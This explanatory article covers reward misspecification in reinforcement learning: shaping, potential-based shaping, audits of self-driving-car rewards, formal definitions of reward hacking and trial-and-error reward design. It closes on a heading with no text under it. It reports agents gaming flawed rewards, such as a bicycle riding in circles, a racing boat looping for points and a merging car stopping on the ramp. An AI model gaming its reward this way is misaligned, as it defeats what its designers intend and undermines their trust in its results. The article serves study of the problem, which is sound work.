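# Reward functions with too many terms: misspecification, unstable training and the proposed remedies

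## Reward functions, shaping terms and three ways a sum of terms can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns a behaviour by trial and error. At each step the program receives an observation, such as the speed of a car and the distance to the car ahead, and outputs an action, such as a change of throttle. The learned rule that maps observations to actions is called the policy. A separate rule, the reward function, produces a number after each action, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of these numbers. Engineers use reinforcement learning for robots, self-driving cars, game-playing programs and language models.

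Designers specify a task through its reward function. For all but simple tasks, they usually add up many terms rather than reward success alone, with each term encouraging something that looks useful, such as keeping to the lane, keeping the ride smooth or continuing to move. Critics of this practice argue that the sum often favours behaviour nobody wanted and makes training unstable, slow and expensive. Defenders answer that many policies would never learn anything without the extra terms.

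### Returns, task metrics and weighted sums

An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Most algorithms discount later rewards. They multiply each further step's reward by another factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value, while with γ = 1 it counts in full. Because γ is part of the objective, changing it can change which policy is best.

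The designer judges a policy by a separate measure, the task metric, such as whether the car reached its destination without a crash or how far the robot walked before it fell. A reward function is misspecified if it ranks policies differently from the designer, especially if the policy with the highest return is not the one the designer wants. The visible result is reward hacking, in which a policy earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not want.

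The simplest way to keep the reward aligned with the task metric is to reward only success. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) gives the example of an instruction to make a cup of coffee, with a reward only at the end. Such a reward is sparse. A program that starts with random actions must find the cup, fill the machine and switch it on before it receives a nonzero reward, and until then the training algorithm has no signal to learn from. A dense reward gives a nonzero number at almost every step.

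Hand-built dense rewards usually take the form of a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the small example of a mobile robot that must dock at a charging station or similar target. Its reward at each step is the negative weighted sum of the squared distance from the dock, the squared speed and the squared acceleration command. The task metric is whether the robot ends up docked, which none of these terms measures directly, though the distance term comes closest. The other two describe how the designer wants the robot to move as it docks, and a heavy weight on acceleration will make it creep.

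Addition also lets one term make up for another. In an example from the documentation of Isaac Sim, a robot simulator, a wheeled robot should drive in a commanded direction. One term rewards forward speed and another rewards facing the right way. Because the two are added, the robot can collect reward for either one, and the documentation compares the sum to a logical "or". It then replaces the sum with a product, which works more like an "and". But two negative factors multiply to a positive number, so a robot that faces away from the commanded direction and reverses along it also collects reward.

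### How training uses the reward

Policy-gradient methods represent the policy as a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. The algorithm runs the policy for a number of episodes and records what happened. It then shifts the network's parameters, θ, so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. In symbols, the direction of the shift is an average over episodes:

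∇J(θ) = E[ G · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here J is the expected return, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the action at step t, and each gradient is the parameter change that would raise that probability fastest. The method needs no model of the physics, but its estimates are noisy because the algorithm estimates the average from a limited number of episodes and chance affects each one.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common default for training robots in simulation. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state, and uses the difference between the actual and predicted return in place of G. This removes the noise that the critic can predict. PPO also clips its objective so that a single batch of data gives no incentive to move an action's probability beyond a set range. It splits each batch into small random mini-batches and updates the networks on each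 in turn. After a few passes over the whole batch, it discards the data and collects more.

A random seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. It fixes the initial network parameters, the sampled actions and the chance events in the simulator. Two runs with identical rewards but different seeds can produce very different policies, so a result from one run is weak evidence, and Lee recommends using several seeds.

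### Shaping and the bicycle

A shaping reward is extra reward that hints at how to do a task. In the coffee example, a small bonus for picking up the cup gives the algorithm something to learn from on the first day, but the bonus also becomes part of the objective.

The classic case is nearly thirty years old. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On half of each circle it was approaching the goal and collecting reward, and the other half cost nothing. (Later papers, Mirchandani and colleagues among them, often have the bicycle circling the goal.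 In the original account it never got that far.)

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), gives a simple numerical version of the case. Four positions lie in a row, with the goal after the last. Every move has a reward of −1, except the final move into the goal, which has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each of the three moves that bring the bicycle closer to the last position. A step forward now gives −1 + 3 = 2, while a step back still gives −1. The bicycle can therefore step forward and back to where it started for a net reward of 1.

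Without discounting, the direct ride from the first position earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. The bicycle earns more than that after 107 loops, and its total has no upper limit. Discounting can hide this flaw. At γ = 0.99, an endless loop is worth about 51 and the direct ride about 103, so the best policy is still to ride to the goal. At γ = 0.999, the loop is worth about 501 and the ride about 106. A designer who tested the bonus at the lower value and later raised γ, perhaps to make the policy more far-sighted, would see the bicycle start looping instead of riding to the goal, for no obvious reason.

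The best-known later case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Their trained boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The targets were part of the game's existing score rather than a hint added to help training, but they did the same harm as the bicycle's bonus.

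### Potential-based shaping

The bicycle's bonus fails because it pays for progress and never takes the money back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the exact form that a repair must take. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), the potential, which might be a rough estimate of how close the state is to success. The shaping reward for a move from s to s′ is then the discounted change in potential:

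F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The effect on the return follows from writing out the sum. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Everything in the middle cancels, like the sections of a telescope sliding into each other, and what remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Over n steps the total is

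γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In an infinite task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the discounted potential of the current state shrinks to zero over time, so shaping changes the total return by −Φ(s₀). The start state is fixed before the policy takes its first action, so this shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

When γ = 1, the total shaping reward is the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, so any loop adds zero. Klassen gives the bicycle's four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 again at the goal. A step forward still gets a bonus of 3, but a step back now gets a penalty of 3.

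| | No shaping | Bonus for approach only | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One loop, forward and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Direct ride to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

The loop reduces the total reward by 2, as it does without shaping, and the direct ride is again the best option.

Episodes that can end in different places need one more precaution. If a time limit stops the bicycle before it reaches the goal, the leftover γⁿΦ(sₙ) depends on where the bicycle is, and a policy can gain by waiting in a high-potential position until time runs out. Setting the potential to zero at the last step of every episode removes the leftover. Marek Grzes published this correction in 2017, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes it.

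Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, the potential form is the only change that is safe in every environment. Any other added reward may make a worse policy come out best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The result does not cover how quickly training finds the best policy. In a small grid world from a University of Queensland textbook, where the potential rises with closeness to the goal and γ is 0.9, a step towards the goal from one square brings a shaping reward of 0.12 and a step away brings −0.24, so the program gets useful guidance on its first move. When the textbook's program learned a larger grid, its early episodes were shorter with shaping than without. But according to the textbook, a poor potential can lengthen training, even though the best policy stays the same.

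### Three claims that need separate evidence

Long reward functions can fail in three ways, which complaints about them tend to conflate. First, the reward may have the wrong optimum, so that the policy with the highest return is not the one the designer wants. Second, the optimum may be right, but training does not reach it. Third, training may reach it only after the designer has used many runs to find workable weights. Each fault needs its own evidence, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. Potential-based shaping, for instance, guards only against the wrong optimum.

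Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a slight bonus can produce a wrong optimum, unlike the large, careless one in the bicycle example. Their example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. A successful attempt leads to a stepping stone with a reward of −1, where the program can stay or move on. Moving on leads to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends the program back to the common state. The program is judged by its average reward per step.

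With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a policy that always moves on spends nearly all its time trying to leave the common state and averages about 0.97 per step. If the designer raises the stepping stone's reward from −1 to 5 to encourage progress, staying there forever yields 5 per step, while moving on yields about 1.03 because the goal is reached so rarely. The best policy under the new reward therefore stays at the stepping stone, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. Any stepping-stone reward above 0.99, about a hundredth of the goal's reward, has the same effect.

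Marklund and colleagues trace this sensitivity to two features of the environment. The program cannot visit the rewarding states often, and it can stay with little penalty in states that are only on the way to them. Their theorem covers only this small example, and they leave a general version to future work. Both features are common, however. For example, a car reaches its destination once per trip but can stay in the middle of its lane for as long as it drives.

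Training can also stop short of a good optimum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how a car can settle into following slow vehicles when designers supplement existing safety rewards with a bonus for staying near the lane's centre line. The survey calls this a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a much better one exists.

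Some invented numbers show how a car could get stuck there. Suppose following a slow lorry gives a return of 50, overtaking cleanly gives 80 and crashing gives −200. A skilled driver should overtake. A half-trained policy that crashes in one overtaking attempt out of five averages 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 200 = 24, which is less than 50, so the algorithm makes overtaking rarer. Overtaking has the higher average return only once the crash rate falls below about 11 per cent, and the policy will not get enough practice to bring the rate down.

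A car stuck behind a lorry looks the same whether the reward or the training is at fault. One check is to use the same reward function to score a policy known to be good, such as a human driver's. If that policy scores higher than the trained one, training has fallen short. If it scores lower, the fault is in the reward, because the bad behaviour earns more. The CoastRunners boat scored more points than human players, so more training would not have brought it to the finish line. For the slow car, the result would depend on the weights of the reward terms, and shaping can also change which behaviour earns the most reward, according to the survey.

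### Noise in a weighted sum

Training can also fall short because the number it learns from is too noisy. Each term in a sum brings its own random variation. For two terms X and Y, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the weighted sum is

Var(w₁X + w₂Y) = w₁²Var(X) + w₂²Var(Y) + 2w₁w₂Cov(X, Y)

The covariance in the last part is zero when the terms vary independently, positive when they tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

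Suppose the total reward for an episode is a weighted sum of two independent terms. The task term has a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1, and a penalty for jerky motion has a standard deviation of 10 and a weight of 0.5. The variance of the total is 1 + 0.25 × 100 = 26. The task term contributes less than 4 per cent of that variance, although its weight is twice the penalty's.

This matters because the algorithm has to judge policies from a finite number of episodes. Estimating the average return with a standard error of 0.25 takes 16 episodes with the task term alone and 416 with the penalty added. After 16 episodes, a real improvement of 0.5 in the task term would be clear without the penalty but indistinguishable from noise with it. Because the formula squares the weights, cutting the penalty's weight to 0.25 reduces the number of episodes needed to 116, but it also weakens an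 incentive that the designer presumably wanted.

The same swings pass into the policy gradient, which multiplies the return by a direction of change. If the jerks come from potholes that the policy cannot avoid, the penalty provides no useful signal, and its effect on the gradient averages out to zero over enough data, though not within any one mini-batch. PPO's critic reduces this noise only to the extent that it can predict the potholes. Each term's share of the total can also change during training. A robot that learns to move faster may jerk more, and a term that was negligible in the first hour can dominate the total by the tenth. Reward-term volatility here means large swings in how much each term contributes, within a run or between runs.

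Noise increases the number of runs needed to find good weights, because when a designer tries two settings once each, the difference in results may come from the random seeds. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant does not change the best policy, so five terms leave four ratios to choose. Trying three values for each ratio gives 81 settings, and five seeds per setting make 405 training runs. A sixth term raises that to 1,215. In practice designers adjust a few weights by hand and stop when the behaviour looks right, which takes fewer runs but leaves most combinations untried. Jeon, Heim and colleagues write in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that designing and tuning rewards is often the main challenge in getting reinforcement learning to work. Lee advises designers to track task success and each reward term separately during training,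 because the total can rise through a term that has little to do with the task.

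## An audit of nineteen reward functions for self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines the reward functions in 19 published papers on self-driving cars to see how common faults like those in the bicycle and boat cases are in ordinary research. It finds faults in nearly all of the functions.

Thirteen of the 19 papers were all that the auditors could find on reinforcement learning for driving at leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals when they began. The other six came from respected venues devoted to driving. The auditors picked 10 of the 19 as focus papers, arbitrarily by their own account, and wrote to the researchers behind them for details missing from the published versions. The results therefore describe academic work up to about 2020 and don't directly cover the reward functions that car companies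 keep private.

### Eight checks

The audit consists of eight checks, most of which need no training run. In the journal version (2023), failing any of the first five means the reward function is flawed, while failing any of the last three is a warning. In an earlier version, a missing term was only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Terms reward a way of driving rather than an outcome, with no safeguard | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
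| 2. Order of preference | The function ranks two drives the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 functions |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The function allows more risk than people would | All 9 functions |
| 4. Loopholes | The trained policy behaves badly in a way that earns reward | One mild case |
| 5. Missing terms | No term measures an outcome that people care about | All 10 focus papers |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
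| 7. Trial and error | Designers tune the reward until the policy looks right | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 focus papers |

The fourth check may have found so little because designers adjust their rewards by trial and error. A designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward before publishing.

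### Goals and hints

The first check depends on distinguishing outcomes, such as arriving, crashing and burning fuel, from habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane. A term that rewards a habit is a hint. Knox and colleagues follow the standard textbooks, which advise designers to reward what they want achieved and leave the method to the learner.

The hints in the 13 papers included a bonus for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes, for coming close to other vehicles and for steering in any direction but straight ahead. One paper penalised the car for having its turn signal on. Sorting terms this way takes judgement, and two further papers were arguable cases. Eight of the 13 were focus papers, and none of these separated its hints from its goals or discussed a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping. Only one of the eight discussed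 any harm from its hints, reporting that its car in a racing game missed the best line partly because it always tried to stay in the centre of the track.

Goals can also crowd each other out. A term for fuel cost, for example, might discourage a car from accelerating out of danger. But a trade between two goals can leave people better off. Suppose a faster route saves the passenger time worth £2 and burns an extra £1 of fuel. A policy that takes it does worse on fuel, but the people concerned are £1 better off overall. A penalty for changing lanes can lead to a trade that benefits nobody. If a pedestrian is stumbling along the kerb, a policy that keeps to its lane collects slightly more reward, but nobody gains anything in return for the added danger. Under strong optimisation, a policy can keep making trades of this second kind, so that its return rises while its driving gets worse.

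The argument assumes that the goals have the right weights, which designers rarely know. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. Some of the prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, its measure for small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. But Knox and colleagues knew of no driving policy trained on such a reward, and some goals are hard to write down in any unit. If the reward for progress is the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

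### A crash halfway or a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues estimated the returns of two cars, one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one that never leaves its parking space. Anyone affected would prefer the parked car. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten focus papers; in the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible. In seven of the nine, the car that crashed had the higher return. One of the seven was the racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.

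The reward function in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 per km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 for moving fully into the opposite lane and 0.00002 times the collision damage, which Knox and colleagues say is measured from 0 to 1. On a 1 km route with a top speed of 60 km/h, a car that crashes halfway gets 500 points for distance and 3 for speed and loses about 2, for a return of 501. The parked car gets 0, and a car that completes the trip gets 1,003.

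Another paper, about driving through a roundabout, had a collision penalty of 10 and a speed reward of at most 5. The car receives the speed reward ten times a second but the collision penalty only once, so a crash cancels the reward from about a fifth of a second of good driving. Over 125 metres, a car that crashes halfway has a return of 601.5, while a parked car has a return of −50. Inspecting the terms one at a time won't reveal this error, because it depends on how often each term applies during an episode.

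These estimates leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Including it would not improve the result for a function that rewards progress along the way, because the crash comes at the end and discounting shrinks its penalty more than the earlier rewards.

The two functions that ranked the parked car higher were the only two of the nine without hints, but nine functions are too few to show that hints cause the error. In the examples above, steady rewards for speed and distance caused the error, and distance along the route is close to a real goal.

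### How much risk a reward function allows

A reward function that ranks parking above a certain crash may still rank it below a likely one. The third check measures this. Suppose a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. The indifference point is the value of p at which setting off has the same expected return as staying parked:

G(idle) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

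Suppose, as an invented example, that a successful trip returns 100, staying parked returns 0 and a crash halfway returns −50. If p is the probability of a successful trip, driving and staying parked have the same expected return when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 1/3. At this success rate, the car completes an average of one trip for every two that end in a crash. Those three trips cover two route lengths in total, or one route length per crash. If the route is 10 km long, any policy that averages more than 10 km between crashes has a higher expected return than staying parked.

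The two functions that passed the second check did poorly here. One, for crossing intersections, subtracts 0.01 at every 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. The estimated returns are 0.8 for success, −1 for waiting until the 20-second time limit and −10.1 for a crash, so crossing and waiting have equal expected returns when the probability of success is p = 0.835. Under this function, waiting is better only if the car crashes on more than about one crossing in six. Converted to distance, the indifference point is 0.11 km per collision. The other function, for driving through crowds, has an indifference point of 1.02 km per collision.

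Knox and colleagues compared these figures with American accident statistics. They roughly estimated that drunk drivers aged 16 to 17 travel about 2,000 km between collisions, some 2,000 times the distance that the stricter of the two functions requires. The remaining seven functions require no minimum distance, because under them even a guaranteed crash scores higher than parking.

The comparison is crude. The two functions cover only short stretches of road at intersections and bends, where a car probably meets more danger per kilometre than on a whole journey, and the returns depend on assumptions about speed and route length. The human figures count only collisions reported to the police. Still, the gap is 2,000 to 1, so even a fairly large error would not close it.

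### The car that learns not to move

Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties low. In the invented example, the return for a crash would have to fall from −50 to about −20,000 for the indifference point to reach 2,000 km per collision on a 10 km route. Matching a sober teenager, whose risk in the same estimate is 37 times lower, would require a return of about −740,000.

Early in training, such a penalty can discourage the agent from driving at all, just as the agent behind the slow lorry was discouraged from overtaking. If one trip in ten ends in a crash that counts for −20,000, driving has an expected return of −1,910, while parking has a return of 0.

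Some experiments seem to support this objection. In *DriveMind* (2025), a policy trained with PPO on a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise settled at a speed near zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reward gave nothing for arriving, which made parking the best available policy. The fault was the missing goal, not the size of the penalty. A richer reward function in the same paper provides better evidence. It rewarded driving forward, but large safety penalties dominated it and the car was often too cautious. Designers may then add another term to get the car moving. For instance, the reward in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines a dominant collision penalty with a penalty for unnecessary stops.

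Knox and colleagues answer that a lenient penalty solves the problem only for a while. The weight that discourages crashes without stopping the car depends on how well the car already drives, so it would have to rise as the policy improves. They propose first setting the true penalty according to the risk people would accept on real roads. Training can then begin with a smaller penalty and raise it step by step to the true value. After that, the policy trains on the true reward, so the earlier leniency can't change which policy is best. Another option is to start from a policy that already drives tolerably well.

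They tested neither proposal, and they leave it to future work to show that a car can learn from a reward that passes the first three checks. If the penalty rises faster than the driving improves, the car will still learn to stay parked.

### Reviews and measures since the audit

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most driving papers still added their terms together. They also warn against penalizing the car for time, because if an obstacle blocks the road, the penalty for waiting can grow larger than the penalty for driving into it. The intersection function above deducts 0.05 for each second of waiting, so without a time limit a blocked car would lose more by waiting for over 200 seconds than by crashing. They suggest replacing weights with a rulebook, which ranks rules by priority so that no amount of saved time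 could make up for a collision.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" found no method for validating a driving reward other than its eight checks, and describes them as hard to apply by hand. A person can check how a reward ranks a parked car against a crash, but can't go through every behaviour that the reward might encourage in city traffic.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the second check into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of drives, and the designer computes how the reward function ranks the same pairs. The score is

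σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

where P is the number of pairs ranked the same way by both and Q the number ranked in opposite ways. X₀ counts pairs that are tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ counts pairs that are tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 complete disagreement.

People rank the audit's three drives with success first, parking second and a crash last. The 2017 CARLA function puts the crash second, so it agrees with people on two pairs and disagrees on one, which gives it a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The intersection function scores a perfect 1, even though it tolerates a crash on one crossing in six. To catch that, the designer has to include gambles in the comparison, such as a policy that crashes on every tenth trip. The coefficient allows this because it can compare distributions of drives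 as well as single ones. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends its use from tuning rewards to learning them.

Newer driving rewards combine their terms in different ways. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still sums terms for distance, speed, lane position and the final outcome. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by factors for driving quality and sets the return to −5 for any stretch with a collision.

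### Redundant and missing terms

Two terms overlap when they measure the same outcome. Knox and colleagues give the example of a collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs. Both count damage to the car itself, but only the first counts harm to other people. Suppose a car must either hit a wall, doing 6 units of damage to itself, or hit another vehicle, doing 8 units of damage to that vehicle. Hitting the wall is better if each kind of damage counts once, but if damage to the car counts twice, the penalty for hitting the wall rises to 12 and the policy learns to hit the other vehicle. The designer can fix this by splitting the collision penalty into its parts and dropping the part that repair costs already cover. The overlap may be hard to notice in a function with a dozen terms.

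If a reward function has no term for passenger comfort, it doesn't penalize the car for braking hard to save time. Knox and colleagues listed eight kinds of outcome that a driving reward should cover, including fuel consumption, obedience to the law and effects on people outside the car. By their reading, which they admit is subjective, all 10 focus papers lacked at least one. The intersection function has only three terms, for time, collisions and arrival. Comfort is often left out, and Abouelazm and colleagues cite nine papers that omit it.

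The audit therefore doesn't support a general rule that fewer terms are better. Passing the first check means removing hints and passing the fifth means adding outcomes, so a reward function that passed both could have as many terms as the one it replaced.

### When a shorter reward is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when training uses a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the functions rank in opposite ways:

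J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two functions. If no such policies exist, the functions are unhackable, and raising the return under the proxy can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe. A proxy that rewards only the attic is unsafe because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, while the owner would prefer the bedroom and kitchen. Ignoring differences in value can also make a proxy unsafe. A proxy that treats the rooms as equal is safe when they are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not when the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

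Even the safe proxies are safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, whereas policies in reinforcement learning usually pick actions with some probability. For example, under the proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom, a policy that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else scores 0.5, the same as under the true reward. A policy that cleans the attic 40 per cent of the time and always cleans the kitchen scores lower under the proxy, at 0.4, but higher under the true reward, at 1.4.

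Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. Their abstract mentions only the first case, a constant reward. The result holds because expected return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, multiplied by how often the policy is expected to take that action there. Small changes in probabilities can shift these frequencies in any direction that the environment allows. Unless the two returns rise in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't avoid the problem. But for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, a useful unhackable proxy exists.

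A reward for arriving without a crash is thus hackable relative to everything people want from a car, and so is a reward with 20 terms, unless it ranks every policy exactly as people would. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

It also shows only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that training is unlikely to produce, such as one in which a dishwashing robot solves climate change and leaves the plates dirty. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states formally. This definition starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs if the best policy under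 the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. For a car, this would mean that training made the driving worse than it was at the start.

### Stronger policies and flawed proxies

The harm a flawed reward does depends partly on how well the policy can exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained policies on nine flawed proxy rewards that they wrote, increasing the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of these the policy's behaviour changed suddenly.

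In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a busy highway. The true goal was to keep commutes short and acceleration low, but the proxy replaced commute time with average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the merging car on the ramp. This left its passengers stuck but raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down.

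In these experiments, leaving out an outcome or measuring the wrong one did more harm than misjudging a weight, although the experiments are often used as a warning about badly chosen weights. Four of the nine proxies had the right terms with the wrong weights, and only one of them, which penalised lane changes too lightly, got worse with larger networks. Another of the four, in the Atari game, lowered the true reward when training went on for longer. Of the four proxies that measured the wrong thing or left something out, three got worse. One of these ignored the political cost of COVID restrictions, and the larger network imposed restrictions early, when the public could see little sign of illness. The remaining proxy measured speed only near the merge, and it failed too. The nine proxies were hand-picked and the policies were small networks in simulators, so the results can't settle which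 kind of error is most dangerous.

Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards early in training and when the proxy reward was highest. It was positive in most settings, including some in which the larger networks went wrong. A designer who saw both rewards rise together in a small trial would have had no warning of what a larger network would do.

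## Reward design by trial and error: thirty experts, then language models

The driving teams in the audit tuned their rewards by trial and error, as most designers do. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of these, 22 had used trial and error for their latest reward function, and seven had seen a policy exploit a loophole. The researchers also studied the practice in a controlled experiment, using a task small enough for a computer to work out the best policy for any reward function. They could therefore tell whether a bad result came from a reward function that favored the wrong policy or from training that failed to find the best one.

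### The Hungry Thirsty task

The Hungry Thirsty task takes place on a small grid with walls. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and an episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent is not thirsty, and it prevents hunger for one step. Drinking ends thirst, but thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each later step. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

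The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so four numbers describe it: the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither, in that order. The task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer who wants to hint that water is useful can raise the second number, which rewards a hungry agent for having drunk.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped the combinations that obviously favour staying at the water. This left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the return it expects from each action in each state. They then ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the task metric, and repeated the exercise with other discount factors and learning rates. (The learning rate sets how far each new experience shifts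 the table.)

They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards hand-written by experts: Q-learning, PPO, A2C (another policy-gradient method with a critic) and DDQN (which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network). The rank correlation is 1 if two settings put the rewards in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

| Rewards | Settings compared | Rank correlation |
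|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

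A correlation of 0.07 means that the two settings put about 53 or 54 of every 100 pairs of rewards in the same order, barely more than the 50 expected by chance. Random variation explains some of the disagreement, since two identical settings with different seeds would also order some pairs differently, but it does not explain the extreme cases. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN agents had about 232,000 steps without hunger over their whole training, and A2C agents had 107. In 30 new runs the gap narrowed but was still large, at about 139,000 steps against 15,000.

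Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting. A reward r₁ overfits a setting D₁ (an algorithm with its parameters and environment) if some other reward r₂ gives a worse task metric M in that setting but a better one across the wider range of settings D:

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

Overfitting a reward to one algorithm undermines comparisons with others. If a team tunes a reward until its own algorithm works and then runs another algorithm on the same reward, the other may perform worse only because nobody tuned the reward for it. Booth and colleagues advise writing two rewards, one that defines the task and one that can be adjusted to help training.

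Despite the low correlations, some rewards work well across settings. At a discount factor of 0.99, the best of the 5,196 rewards was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. Over 1,000 further runs per setting, it also matched the best reward found for a discount factor of 0.5 and outperformed the one found for 0.8. This reward ignores thirst, so it is the task metric on another scale. Among the 107 handwritten rewards, the unaltered task metric came first with both PPO and A2C. With the higher learning rate, however, the hunger-only reward did clearly worse than [−0.1, −0.1, 1.0, 0.05], which gives far more reward for being only thirsty than for being neither hungry nor thirsty.

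### Thirty experts and one hour

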